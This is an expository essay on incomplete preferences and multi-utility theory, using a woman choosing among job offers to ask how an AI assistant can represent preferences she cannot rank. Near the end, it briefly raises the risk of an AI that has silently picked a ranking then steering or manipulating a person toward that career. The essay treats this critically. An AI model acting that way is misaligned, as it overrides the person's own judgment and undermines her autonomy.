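By independence, the lottery on the right is at least as good as the same lottery with $s$ in place of $r$. The lottery on the left is therefore at least as good as this mixture of $q$ and $s$. Both lotteries contain the same share of $s$, so we can remove it, again by independence, to get $p \succsim q$. The draft assumes only that mixing preserves rankings and uses continuity to show that removing a common part also preserves them. It credits both steps to an unpublished 1998 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

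The next step is to collect all the shifts that the person finds acceptable:

$$K = \{\lambda (p - q) : \lambda > 0 \text{ and } p \succsim q\}.$$

The set $K$ is a convex cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two. Independence and transitivity ensure that the sum of two acceptable shifts is acceptable. If $p \succsim q$ and $p' \succsim q'$, then an even mixture of $p$ and $p'$ is at least as good as one of $q$ and $p'$, which is at least as good as one of $q$ and $q'$. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary. By the argument above, $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when $p - q$ lies in $K$, so the cone fully determines the preference relation.

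With only three offers, A, B and C, the cone fits in a plane. If A gains probability $a$ and B gains $b$, then C loses $a + b$. The career-weighted function changes by $10a + 2b - 5(a+b) = 5a - 3b$, and the home-weighted function by $5b - 3a$. The cone contains the shifts for which neither change is negative. These shifts form a wedge. They move probability from C to A and B, with A receiving between three-eighths and five-eighths of the probability moved.

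The functions can also be found from the wedge. Suppose that nobody has written down any utilities, but that the woman says which coin tosses between A and B she would accept in place of C. She accepts those with a chance of A from three-eighths to five-eighths, and no others. At the lower edge of this range, some function must give the toss and C the same number, so that

$$\tfrac38\, u(A) + \tfrac58\, u(B) = u(C).$$

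Setting $u(C) = 0$ and $u(A) = 5$ gives $u(B) = -3$. Adding 5 to each value gives the career-weighted function, with 10 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. The upper edge gives the home-weighted function in the same way.

In general, the edges become flat surfaces called hyperplanes. If a lottery $p$ is not at least as good as a lottery $q$, the shift $p - q$ lies outside $K$. Because $K$ is a closed convex cone, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a hyperplane through the origin with all of $K$ on one side, possibly touching it, and $p - q$ strictly on the other. This hyperplane corresponds to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. No shift in $K$ lowers expected utility under this function, so the function respects everything that the person accepts. The shift from $q$ to $p$ does lower it, so the function gives $p$ a lower expected utility than $q$.

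Let $U$ be the set of all utility functions whose value no shift in $K$ lowers. Then $p \succsim q$ if and only if every function in $U$ gives $p$ at least as high a value as $q$, which is what a multi-utility representation requires.

The same picture shows why people with complete preferences need only one function. If preferences are complete, then for every shift, either the shift or its reverse lies in $K$. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes how the cone then widens to a half-space and the set of functions shrinks to one. A half-space is bounded by only one hyperplane. A narrower cone leaves more pairs unranked and lies on one side of more hyperplanes.

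Three utility functions are always enough when there are three outcomes, but four outcomes can require infinitely many. With four outcomes, the cone lies in three dimensions and may be round, like an ice-cream cone. Each function contributes one flat boundary, so it takes infinitely many to describe a round cone exactly. The functions therefore need not match a short list of recognisable concerns such as career and home.

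### Sets that represent the same preferences

In the classical theorem, two utility functions represent the same preferences if they differ only in their zero point and unit. Dubra and colleagues prove a counterpart for sets. Adding all constant functions to a utility set $U$, and then all sums, positive multiples and limits of the resulting functions, gives a closed convex cone, written $\langle U \rangle$. Two sets $U$ and $V$ represent the same preferences exactly when $\langle U \rangle = \langle V \rangle$. The cone $\langle U \rangle$ is the largest set of functions that represents the same preferences as $U$.

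Each function can therefore have its own zero and unit. Suppose we multiply all the career-weighted numbers by 100 and add 7 to all the home-weighted ones. Offer A now has the numbers 1,000 and 9, A− has 900 and 8, B has 200 and 17, and C has 500 and 12. A is still higher than A− on both functions, and the functions still disagree about the other five pairs. A fair coin toss between A and B now has 600 and 13, which is still higher than C on both. The new numbers represent the woman's preferences just as well as the old ones.

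The functions in the utility set therefore share no common scale. In the original table, A leads B by 8 on the career-weighted function and B leads A by 8 on the other. With the new numbers, the leads are 800 and 8. Both tables represent her preferences equally accurately, so the relative sizes of the leads have no meaning. An AI system that knew $U$ could reproduce her answer about any two options, including that she can't rank them. But any rule that chooses among unranked options by adding or comparing numbers across functions would need a common scale from another source.

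Comparisons of utility gaps within one function are meaningful. In the career-weighted function, the gap between A and C is always five-thirds of the gap between C and B, however one rescales the function. This ratio determines the three-eighths limit on the coin tosses she accepts.

Evren compares a person with a utility set to a coalition of people who respect the Pareto rule, under which one option is at least as good as another for the group only if it is at least as good for every member. The coalition's ranking has gaps wherever its members disagree, and, as economists know, their utilities need not be on a common scale either. The comparison helps with the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the woman is made up of a careerist and a homebody who disagree, because many different sets of functions represent her preferences, including sets that contain all the averages of the original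 two.

The members of a group can themselves have incomplete preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) assigns each member of a society a set of utility functions of the kind Dubra and colleagues describe, and assigns another to the planner who has to form a preference for all of them.

### Choosing among sure outcomes

Any reflexive and transitive relation has a multi-utility representation, whether or not the options are lotteries. To construct one, let each option $z$ have a function that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as $z$ and 0 to the rest. If $x \succsim y$, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to $y$ also assigns 1 to $x$. Conversely, suppose that every function assigns $x$ at least as high a number as $y$. The function for $y$ assigns 1 to $y$ by reflexivity, so it must also assign 1 to $x$, which means that $x \succsim y$.

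Such functions are crude, and economists usually want continuous ones, so that similar options receive similar numbers. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, found lists of continuous utilities for preferences that are, in a certain sense, "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, showed that the requirements for a continuous representation are generally "surprisingly weak", except when the set of utilities has to be finite.

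A single function can't represent an incomplete preference exactly, even over sure outcomes. It can respect every strict preference and every indifference, as in Aumann's approach. But as Gorno and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, if such a function gives two options the same number, we can't tell whether the person is indifferent between them or can't rank them. With a set of functions, the person is indifferent if every function gives the two options equal numbers, and can't rank them if some functions give the first option a higher number while others give the second a higher number.

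Without lotteries, though, only the order of the numbers within each function matters. Someone could change C's numbers from 5 and 5 to 7 and 7 without affecting any comparison among the four sure offers, because C would still lie between A and B on both functions. Once lotteries are allowed, C is worse than a fair coin toss between A and B with 5 and 5, but better with 7 and 7. An assistant that had asked the woman only about pairs of jobs could not know which of these is true. It would also need to ask her about chances of getting them.

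### When there are too many outcomes

The 2004 theorem requires the prizes to form a compact space, so it doesn't cover, for example, sums of money with no upper limit. Dubra and colleagues left open whether the result extends to simple lotteries (those with finitely many possible outcomes) over an arbitrary set of prizes.

Leonetti (2022) showed in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that if the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a finite or infinite list, then every reflexive and transitive relation that satisfies independence and a suitable continuity condition has a utility set. For any uncountable set of outcomes, some relation meets the same conditions but has no utility set.

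The negative result is consistent with the original theorem, even though the sums of money between nothing and a million pounds are uncountable if every fraction of a penny is allowed. Dubra and colleagues treat £100.01 as close to £100, and their continuity condition requires preferences to respect this closeness. Leonetti treats outcomes as separate labels with no distances between them, so his condition requires less.

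McCarthy and colleagues give a counterexample, with a weaker continuity condition than Leonetti's, that shows what goes wrong. They adapt a construction that the mathematician Victor Klee published in 1953. Take one direction in which probability could shift, $b_0$, and uncountably many other independent directions. For every finite group of $n$ of these other directions, suppose that the person accepts the shift

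$$b_0 + \frac{1}{n^2} \times (\text{the sum of the } n \text{ directions}).$$

She accepts these shifts and whatever follows from adding and scaling them, but she doesn't accept $b_0$ alone. A set of utility functions can represent this only if one of them respects all the shifts she accepts and gives $b_0$ a negative value, say $-d$. The values of any $n$ other directions would then have to add up to at least $n^2 d$, an average of at least $nd$ each. But there are uncountably many directions, so infinitely many of them must have values below some common ceiling. If we choose $n$ of these, with $n$ large enough that $nd$ exceeds the ceiling, their average is below $nd$, which is a contradiction. So every function that respects her preferences gives $b_0$ a value of at least zero. An assistant that relied on unanimity among these functions would wrongly conclude that she accepts $b_0$.

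If there were only countably many other directions, their values could rise without limit along a list of them, so no infinite set of them would share a ceiling and the contradiction would disappear. McCarthy and colleagues also found a condition under which the theorem holds in some uncountable cases. There must be a countable list of the person's preferences such that every other preference she has is at most finitely many times stronger than one on the list.

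These limits hardly matter for a person and an assistant who have to communicate. The outcomes they can describe in finite texts form a countable set, because one could list all finite texts in order of length. A more likely problem is that the person's preferences violate one of the axioms. Leonetti shows that if only reflexivity and independence hold, so that even transitivity may fail, the representation needs a family of sets of functions instead of a single set. One lottery is then at least as good as another when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives the first lottery at least as high a number as the second.

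### Incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes

The theory so far has assumed that the probabilities are known, so it covers only incomplete tastes. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of incomplete beliefs. He kept a single utility function and replaced the single probability distribution with a set of them, $\Pi$. If $f$ and $g$ are options whose outcomes depend on the state of the world $s$, then

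$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s \pi(s)\, u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s \pi(s)\, u(g(s)) \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Suppose a start-up offers the woman a job that is worth 10 to her if the company succeeds and 0 if it fails, while a steady job is worth 5. If she thinks the company's chance of success is somewhere between 30% and 60%, the expected utility of the start-up job lies between 3 and 6, so she can't rank it against the steady one. Her tastes are complete here, and the gap in her ranking comes entirely from her beliefs. An assistant might close this gap by investigating the company, but no research would close the gap between A and B, which comes from her tastes.

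Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, study indecisiveness in beliefs and in tastes within one framework, where each option gives a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. Bewley's model represents indecisiveness in beliefs. A single probability distribution with a set of utility functions represents indecisiveness in tastes, and they identify the axioms that characterise this second model. They also show that, given independence and continuity, preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when at least one of the two models represents them. Representing such preferences therefore doesn't require both a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions.

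People may well be indecisive in both beliefs and tastes at once. The experiments on the unknown urn found gaps mainly in beliefs, while those on the word of the day found them mainly in tastes, and deciding whether to take a job at a start-up involves both. The natural representation is a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. Nau explains that such sets are harder to handle because the earlier proof relied on convexity, and a set of pairs is usually not convex. Each pair's value for an outcome in a given state is a probability multiplied by a utility, and the average of two such products usually isn't a product of the same kind.

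For example, suppose there are two states and an outcome's utility runs from 0 to 1. One pair gives the first state a probability of 0.2 and the outcome a utility of 0.2. A second pair sets both numbers to 0.8. Averaging their valuations gives each state a probability of 0.5, but the outcome has a utility of 0.68 in the first state and 0.32 in the second. The average describes someone who likes the same outcome more in one state than in the other, which neither original pair does.

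Nau deals with this by first allowing utilities to depend on the state. For finitely many states and outcomes, much the same argument with cones and hyperplanes then shows that the axioms give a closed convex set of such utilities. Adding the usual axiom that tastes don't depend on the state guarantees only that the set contains at least one pair of a probability distribution and a state-independent utility function. Nau needs a stronger version of the axiom to represent the preferences by such pairs alone.

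An analyst often asks people about probabilities and values separately, then combines every probability distribution with every utility function. Nau notes that this approach arises naturally but lacks a compelling basis in axioms. It can also exaggerate a person's indecision. If her optimism about the start-up always comes with a strong concern for her career, the analyst's list includes combinations that she would never use. Some of these may give conflicting rankings of options that she has no trouble ranking.

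## Aumann's single utility function and an AI that adopts one

A set of utility functions records which pairs a person leaves unranked. Aumann had a more modest aim in 1962. Aumann dropped completeness, kept the other axioms of expected utility theory, and looked for a single function $u$ that never contradicts the person's preferences. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$, it must satisfy

$$p \succ q \implies E_p(u) > E_q(u), \qquad p \sim q \implies E_p(u) = E_q(u).$$

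Economists now call such a function an Aumann utility. No single utility function fully represents the preferences of the woman with the job offers, but she has many Aumann utilities, and an AI system could adopt one of them.

### Why the implications run one way

If $u$ gives $p$ a higher expected utility than $q$, she may prefer $p$ or be unable to rank the two. Aumann could not have also required the converse implications, because if a single function satisfied them, she would be able to rank every pair of lotteries.

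One Aumann utility $u$ for her assigns 6.8 to A, 5.8 to A−, 5.2 to B and 5 to C. It ranks A above A−, as she does, but it also ranks A− above B, which she does not. We can't tell from the numbers which of these rankings is hers. The size of the gap doesn't help, because she ranks A above A−, where the gap is 1, but doesn't rank A against B, where the gap is 1.6. The same $u$ could also exactly represent another woman who has complete preferences and does rank A− above B, so someone who knew only $u$ could not tell which woman it belonged to. In their 2002 draft, Dubra and colleagues count this as a major disadvantage of Aumann's approach, because an Aumann utility contains strictly less information than the preference relation.

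An AI that picks the option with the highest expected Aumann utility $u$ will still never pick one when the person strictly prefers another available option, because the preferred option would have a higher expected $u$. Aumann had noted this merit himself, and Evren calls it the main one of the approach, pointing out that it requires only that a strictly preferred option have a higher expected $u$.

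### Building one from the set

If the utility set $U$ is finite, an Aumann utility is easy to construct. Multiply each function by a positive weight and add them up:

$$u = w_1 u_1 + \dots + w_n u_n, \qquad \text{every } w_i > 0.$$

If she strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, every function in $U$ gives $p$ at least as high a value as $q$, and at least one gives it a higher value, so the sum is higher for $p$. If she is indifferent, every function gives them the same value, so the sums are equal. The numbers 6.8, 5.8, 5.2 and 5 come from a weight of 0.6 on the career-weighted function and 0.4 on the home-weighted one.

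An AI that gives one of the functions zero weight can choose an option that is worse for her. Let offer A′ be the same job as A with one more late evening a month, so that its career-weighted number is 10 and its home-weighted number is 1. Offer A has 10 and 2, so it is better than A′. But an AI that gave all the weight to the career-weighted function would score both jobs 10, and might accept A′ on her behalf while A was still open. A weight of just one thousandth on the home-weighted function would prevent this. A negative weight on that function would be worse than zero, because the AI would then favour A′ over A.

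A completion of her preferences is a complete preference relation that keeps all her strict preferences and indifferences and ranks the remaining pairs. Every Aumann utility gives her a completion, but no utility function represents some completions. For example, an AI could compare options by the career-weighted function and use the home-weighted function only to break ties. It would correctly choose A over A′, but it would violate continuity by accepting any loss of free time for the smallest gain in her career. No pair of positive weights has that effect for all lotteries.

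### How far the theory reaches

The utility set may be infinite, and it isn't possible to give a positive weight to each of uncountably many functions and still get a finite sum. In their 2002 draft, Dubra and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a list of functions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ from $U$ that comes arbitrarily close to every member of it. If she strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, some function in $U$ gives $p$ a higher value, and so does any function on the list that is close enough to it. Each $v_n$ then gets the weight

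$$\frac{2^{-n}}{\lVert v_n \rVert + 1},$$

where $\lVert v_n \rVert$ is the largest absolute value that $v_n$ takes. The weights shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, but none of them is zero. Every preference relation that satisfies the axioms of their multi-utility theorem therefore has a continuous Aumann utility.

That argument needs a compact set of prizes, so that every continuous function on it has a largest value. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Supplement to "Caution and Reference Effects"*, extend it to bundles of goods with no upper limit on the amounts, if the person prefers more to less and each lottery stays within some bounds. The weights in their sum shrink at least as fast as $1/m!$, so the sum is finite for every bundle.

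Aumann was more pessimistic about infinite sets of prizes. He gave an example of a preference relation on an infinite-dimensional space that has no utility of his kind. Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, gave another on a space of countably infinite dimension, along with necessary and sufficient conditions for such a utility to exist. Dubra and colleagues think Aumann was too pessimistic. His example does not concern lotteries, and they assume a slightly stronger form of continuity than he did.

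Maximising an Aumann utility always leads to an unbeaten option, but an unbeaten option may not maximise any Aumann utility. According to Evren, Aumann's 1962 paper and a 1964 correction together show that every unbeaten option does maximise one if the available lotteries form a polyhedron, as they do when the woman can choose any lottery over a finite list of jobs. This can fail if the set has a curved edge. Suppose that the best available combinations of career and free time lie on a smooth curve. The option with the best career is unbeaten, but near it a tiny sacrifice in her career gives a much larger gain in free time, so any positive weight on the home-weighted function favours a different option.

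In the 1964 correction, Aumann reported that Theorem B of the original paper was false as stated. The theorem is true if finitely many linear functions define the preference relation, as the two functions do for the woman with the job offers. It is also true if the original continuity assumption, called the Archimedean axiom, is replaced with either of two stronger versions that already appeared in the 1962 paper. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. Aumann (2019), *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom*, is a one-page correction of what the Econometric Society describes on its *Online Comments* page as a minor error. Neither correction affects the two-line argument for positive weights, which relies on none of these theorems.

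### Sets made only of Aumann utilities

Together, the career-weighted and home-weighted functions represent the woman's preferences exactly, although neither is an Aumann utility. Gorno (2017) showed in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that, under the conditions of the theorem by Dubra and colleagues, a person's preferences always have a multi-utility representation in which every function is an Aumann utility.

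*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* replaces each $u$ in $U$ with all the functions $u + \varepsilon u^*$, where $u^*$ is an Aumann utility and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number. Each new function respects strict preferences, because moving to a strictly preferred lottery never lowers $u$ and always raises $u^*$. The new set also ranks no extra pairs of lotteries. If every function $u + \varepsilon u^*$ gives $p$ at least as high a value as $q$, then so does $u$, as we can see by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero.

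It matters that $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Suppose that an AI's designers kept only the functions that give at least 1% of the weight to career and at least 1% to home. An offer with a career-weighted number of 11 and a home-weighted number of 1.99 is better than A by 1 on career and worse by 0.01 on home, so the woman can't rank the two. But even with only 1% of the weight on career, the weighted gain is 0.01 and the weighted loss is 0.0099, so every function the designers kept puts the new offer above A. Evren proved more generally that no compact set of Aumann utilities, and therefore no finite set, can represent a person's preferences exactly unless her preferences are complete or she has no strict preferences.

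### Two things alignment could mean

An AI could be aligned with the woman's preferences by sharing them, including their gaps. It would have its own utility set, $V$, and would prefer one lottery to another exactly when she does. Alternatively, it could have complete preferences, given by one utility function, that contradict none of hers. It would then rank A and B even though she doesn't.

Dubra and colleagues' uniqueness result implies that the AI shares her preferences exactly when the two sets generate the same closed convex cone, $\langle V \rangle = \langle U \rangle$, even if its functions differ from hers.

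If $V$ generates a smaller cone, the AI ranks pairs that she does not. Suppose that $V$ contains two functions, one with 40% of the weight on career and the other with 60%. Both give A and B more than C's 5, so the AI prefers either job to C, although she can't rank either against C. It still can't rank A against B. Such an AI contradicts none of her preferences, but it adds some without asking her. If $V$ generates a larger cone, the AI fails to rank some pairs that she ranks. For example, if A− paid slightly more than A and the AI had an additional function for salary alone, it couldn't rank A above A−, even though she prefers A after taking salary into account.

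An AI that shares her preferences needs a further rule to choose a job when she can't rank the best ones. It could wait for unanimity, for example, or pick any unbeaten option. An AI with one utility function needs such a rule only to break ties.

### Testing a single function with Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem about groups of people shows how to check that an AI's utility function contradicts none of the woman's preferences. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi studied a society in which the members and the society itself all have complete preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Some of the weights may be negative. If the society also finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, the weights can all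 be zero or more. If it strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever every member finds the first at least as good and at least one member strictly prefers it, the weights can all be positive.

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show that this holds for any list of functions whose joint values form a convex set, if a condition like unanimity links one of the functions to the others. Stronger conditions put stronger limits on the signs of the weights. Expected utilities satisfy convexity because the value of a mixture of two lotteries lies on the line between their values.

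The theorem applies to one person if we treat each function in $U$ as a voter with complete preferences and the AI as the society. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, mention this approach as an alternative proof of their own result for finite sets. The voters all rank one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the woman does, so the AI respects the voters' unanimous judgments if and only if it respects her preferences. Philosophers and economists have long debated whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise the sum of people's welfare. The test for an AI doesn't depend on that debate, because the voters are only functions and have no welfare to add up.

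The job offers show how the test works. Let $c$ be the career-weighted function, $h$ the home-weighted one and $v$ the AI's utility function. Compare a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of C with one that has a 2/3 chance of A− and a 1/3 chance of B. Both have an expected value of 20/3 on the career-weighted function and 4 on the home-weighted one, so the woman is indifferent between them. The AI must be indifferent too, which means that

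$$v(A) + 2v(C) = 2v(A^-) + v(B).$$

This equation determines the fourth of the AI's numbers from the other three. Any function of the form $w_c\, c + w_h\, h + k$ satisfies the equation, and we can choose the weights $w_c$ and $w_h$ and the constant $k$ to match any three numbers. The AI's function must therefore have this form.

The woman's strict preferences require both weights to be positive. She prefers a lottery with a 3/8 chance of A and a 5/8 chance of B to C for sure. The two are equal on the career-weighted function, but the lottery is 2 higher on the home-weighted one. The AI therefore values the lottery at $2w_h$ more than C, and it shares her preference only if $w_h$ is positive. The same argument with the chances of A and B swapped shows that $w_c$ must be positive. Conversely, any two positive weights give an Aumann utility. An AI with a single utility function therefore passes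 the test exactly when its function is a weighted sum of $c$ and $h$ with both weights positive, plus any constant.

Checking only how an AI ranks the four jobs would not show whether it respects the woman's preferences. An AI with utilities of 10 for A, 9 for A−, 5 for C and 1 for B puts A above A−, the only ranking of sure jobs that her preferences require. But it violates the equation, since the left side is 20 and the right side is 19, so it strictly prefers one of two lotteries that she finds equally good. Another AI might have a weight of 1.5 on career and −0.5 on home. It satisfies the equation and also ranks the jobs A, A−, C, B. But it values C at 5 and the lottery with a 3/8 chance of A at 4, although she prefers the lottery, and it would accept extra late evenings for their own sake.

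### Two AIs that both pass

Now consider two AIs that give different positive weights to the woman's career.

| Offer | Career-weighted | Home-weighted | AI with 0.4 on career | AI with 0.6 on career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| A− | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both AIs pass the test. Neither would choose A− when A was available, and both prefer a fair coin toss between A and B to C, as the woman does. But the AI that gives career a weight of 0.4 accepts B for her and the one that gives it 0.6 accepts A, so her life would be very different depending on which AI she used. Her preferences give her no reason to call either AI mistaken or to pick one over the other.

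The weights also mean little on their own, and even equal weights are not neutral, because the two functions share no common scale. If every career-weighted number were multiplied by 100, an AI that puts a weight of 0.4 on career would value A at 401.2 and B at 86, and would choose A.

An AI that contradicts none of her preferences can also take gambles that she could fairly object to. The AI with a weight of 0.4 on career values B 1.6 more than A, and A 1 more than A−. Offered a choice between A for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of A−, it would take the lottery, which it values at 5.24, compared with 5.2 for A. It would accept a 60% risk of a job that she definitely considers worse than A in return for a 40% chance of a job that she doesn't consider better. This doesn't contradict her preferences, because she can't rank the lottery against A either. But if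 the AI ended up with A−, she could fairly complain that it had gambled on a preference for B over A that she didn't have.

A defender of the single function could reply that any system that has to act must settle A against B somehow, and that a fixed pair of weights at least does so consistently. That justifies using the weights to choose between the two jobs, but it doesn't explain why the AI should also take risks on her behalf based on how it settled the matter, which an AI that shared her gaps would not have to do. Nor does it help her notice that the AI settled the matter itself. If she asks whether B is better for her than A, an AI that has only its own function will answer yes, with no record that the answer came from its weights and not from her.

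### Several principals with incomplete preferences

An AI may serve several people, such as the woman and a partner who would have to move with her, and all of them may have incomplete preferences. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to this case in a 2015 journal article. They assume the Pareto principle, which says that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. Each function in the group's utility set must then be a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with no negative weights. This result requires a technical condition, which always holds if the members' sets are finite. If the group only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its functions may include two functions from the same person, one of them with a negative weight.

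The Pareto principle allows the group's preferences to have fewer gaps than those of its members, or more. An AI could take one function from the woman's set and one from her partner's, add them with some weights, and have complete preferences although neither person does. It could also leave unranked every pair of options on which the two disagree, even if each of them could rank all the options alone.

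Suppose the partner has exactly the same preferences as the woman, so neither of them can rank A against B. The Pareto principle limits only which functions the AI may use, so an AI that serves both of them may still adopt the function with 0.6 on career and accept A. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* proposes a further principle, Pareto\*, which rules this out by limiting which functions the AI may leave out. Under Pareto\*, if no member of the group finds $p$ at least as good as $q$, the group must not find $p$ at least as good as $q$ either. The paper proves that if all the functions agree on the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, Pareto\* holds exactly when, for every combination of functions, one from each member's set, the group's utility set contains some weighted sum of them.

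If all the members have the same preferences, the two principles together require the AI to have those preferences, including any gaps. An AI with a single utility function would violate Pareto\* in the couple's case, because it has to rank A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A, and neither partner accepts either ranking. The Pareto principle alone permits an AI that fills in the gaps, so a designer who wants the couple's shared indecision to count also needs Pareto\*.

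## Incomplete preferences distinguished from unknown preferences

An AI that serves the woman with the job offers might hold both the career-weighted and the home-weighted function because her preferences are complete and one of the two represents them, but the AI doesn't know which. Or it might hold both because her preferences are incomplete and both functions are needed to represent them.

Whether the AI is ignorant of some of her preferences or her preferences are incomplete, it can be sure that she prefers A to A−, because the functions agree, but it can't say which of A and B she prefers. If the AI is ignorant, she does prefer one of them and the AI lacks a fact about her. If her preferences are incomplete, she doesn't rank A and B, so the AI may already have all the facts.

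The economist Amartya Sen distinguished tentative from assertive incompleteness. A gap in someone's ranking is tentative if she hasn't ranked the two options yet but might do so with more thought or information. It is assertive if she holds that they can't be ranked. A tentative gap resembles ignorance in that it could still be closed, but until she does the thinking herself, there is no ranking for the AI to find. Drago and colleagues similarly distinguish between failures to compare two options that come from an ambiguous request, incomplete data, or a real conflict between the options. They note that practical methods for learning from human comparisons don't separate these.

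An AI can also face ignorance and incompleteness together. It may know that the woman's preferences have gaps without knowing where the gaps are. It then needs ordinary probabilities over whole sets of utility functions, which it can use to learn about her incomplete preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) complain that AI researchers often confuse ignorance of preferences with incompleteness.

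### What a question is worth

Suppose first that the woman has complete preferences, and that the AI assigns probability 0.6 to the career-weighted function and 0.4 to the home-weighted one. The expected values are 6.8 for A, 5.2 for B and 5 for C, so the AI should take A if it has to choose at once. If it can ask her first, it will learn which function is hers and get her a job worth 10 whatever she answers. Asking therefore raises her expected utility by $10 - 6.8 = 3.2$, and the AI should ask unless the bother to her outweighs that gain.

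Ignorance can also justify a compromise. If C scored 7 on both functions, an AI that couldn't ask should choose C, because 7 is more than 6.8. C isn't her favourite job on either hypothesis, but choosing it limits the damage if the AI's guess about her is wrong.

Now suppose that her preferences are incomplete. The AI asks whether she prefers A or B, and she says that she can't rank them. The AI learns from this that there is a gap, but asking again won't help if the gap is assertive. The 0.6 is not a probability here, since there is no hidden ranking for it to be the probability of. The AI can still calculate 6.8 for A and 5.2 for B, but these are the values of an Aumann utility with a weight of 0.6 on career. By using them, the AI has picked a completion for her, possibly without anyone noticing that there was a choice. A job C with 7 and 7 also no longer protects her against a wrong guess,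 and is just another job that she can't rank against A or B.

The sums under ignorance also depend on how the two functions are scaled, so a designer who averages them has to assume something about how much is at stake for her on each hypothesis. But in this case the assumption at least concerns how to act on a fact that the AI could still find out.

The AI could legitimately predict what she would prefer after long reflection, and the prediction might even help her. A defender of averaging might use the predicted probabilities too, treating a 60% chance that she would come to favour her career like any other uncertain fact. But if her reflection could go either way, depending on whom she talks to first, the 60% describes a preference that she may form later. An AI that acts on it now takes away her opportunity to form one. It may also influence the result, since an assistant that has already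 ranked A first can easily present A in a better light. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this concern about AI systems that influence or manipulate people into particular careers because their designers programmed them to regard those careers as best, although the people had no such preference to begin with.

### How forced comparisons hide the gap

An AI that learns people's preferences by asking them should be able to tell incomplete preferences from ones it doesn't yet know, provided that people can answer "I can't rank these". Usually they aren't given that option. Developers train reward models, which score a language model's outputs, on pairs of answers from which a person has to pick the better one. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start", and their Lemma 4 shows what goes wrong.

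They assume that a person with two utility functions, when she has to choose between options that she can't rank, combines the functions with a weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. She has no settled weight, so she draws a new one each time. The weights come from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on the numbers between 0 and 1, with mean $t$ and strength $s$. The larger $s$ is, the less the weights vary. Write $\Delta_1$ for the amount by which option $x$ exceeds option $y$ on the first function, and $\Delta_2$ for the same on the second. For large $s$, the chance that she picks $x$ is approximately

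$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If the mean career weight is $t = 0.6$ and the strength is $s = 24$, then $\tau = 0.1$. For A against B, $\Delta_1 = 8$ and $\Delta_2 = -8$. The numerator is $4.8 - 3.2 = 1.6$ and the denominator is $0.1 \cdot 16 = 1.6$, so she picks A with probability $\Phi(1)$, about 84%. For A against A−, both differences are 1, so the denominator is zero. No weight could make her pick A−, so she picks A every time.

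| Comparison | Career gap | Home gap | She picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A− | 1 | 1 | always |
| A or C | 5 | −3 | 99% |
| A or B | 8 | −8 | 84% |
| A− or B | 7 | −9 | 65% |
| B or C | −3 | 5 | 60% |

She can't rank A and B, but she had to give an answer each time, so picking B 16% of the time was not a mistake. Anyone who saw only these choices would probably conclude that she has complete preferences and sometimes picks B by mistake, because her majority choices rank the jobs A, A−, B, C, just as the utility function with a weight of 0.6 on career does.

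In principle, an AI could notice from her choices alone that her preferences are incomplete, because her apparent noise doesn't fit the usual model, in which every comparison has the same amount of noise. In units of that noise, an 84% majority for A over B means that A is ahead of B by 1, and a 65% majority for A− over B means that A− is ahead of B by about 0.375. A should then be ahead of A− by 0.625, so the model predicts that she picks A over A− only about 73% of the time, but she always picks A. Her choices vary only when the options have large differences that point in opposite directions, not when the difference is small.

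But this evidence requires many repeated choices by one person, while a reward model typically pools single choices by many people. Someone with one utility function might also produce the same evidence by making more mistakes when two options differ in many respects. And the evidence depends on her drawing a new weight each time. If she always settled conflicts with a weight of exactly 0.6, out of habit, her choices would be identical to those of a person with complete preferences, and no amount of such data would show that hers are incomplete.

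Letting her say "I can't tell" helps, but this answer is ambiguous too. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person with a single utility function who can't discern differences smaller than some threshold $\sigma$. She might leave a pair unranked because the two options are almost equally good, without any conflict between values.

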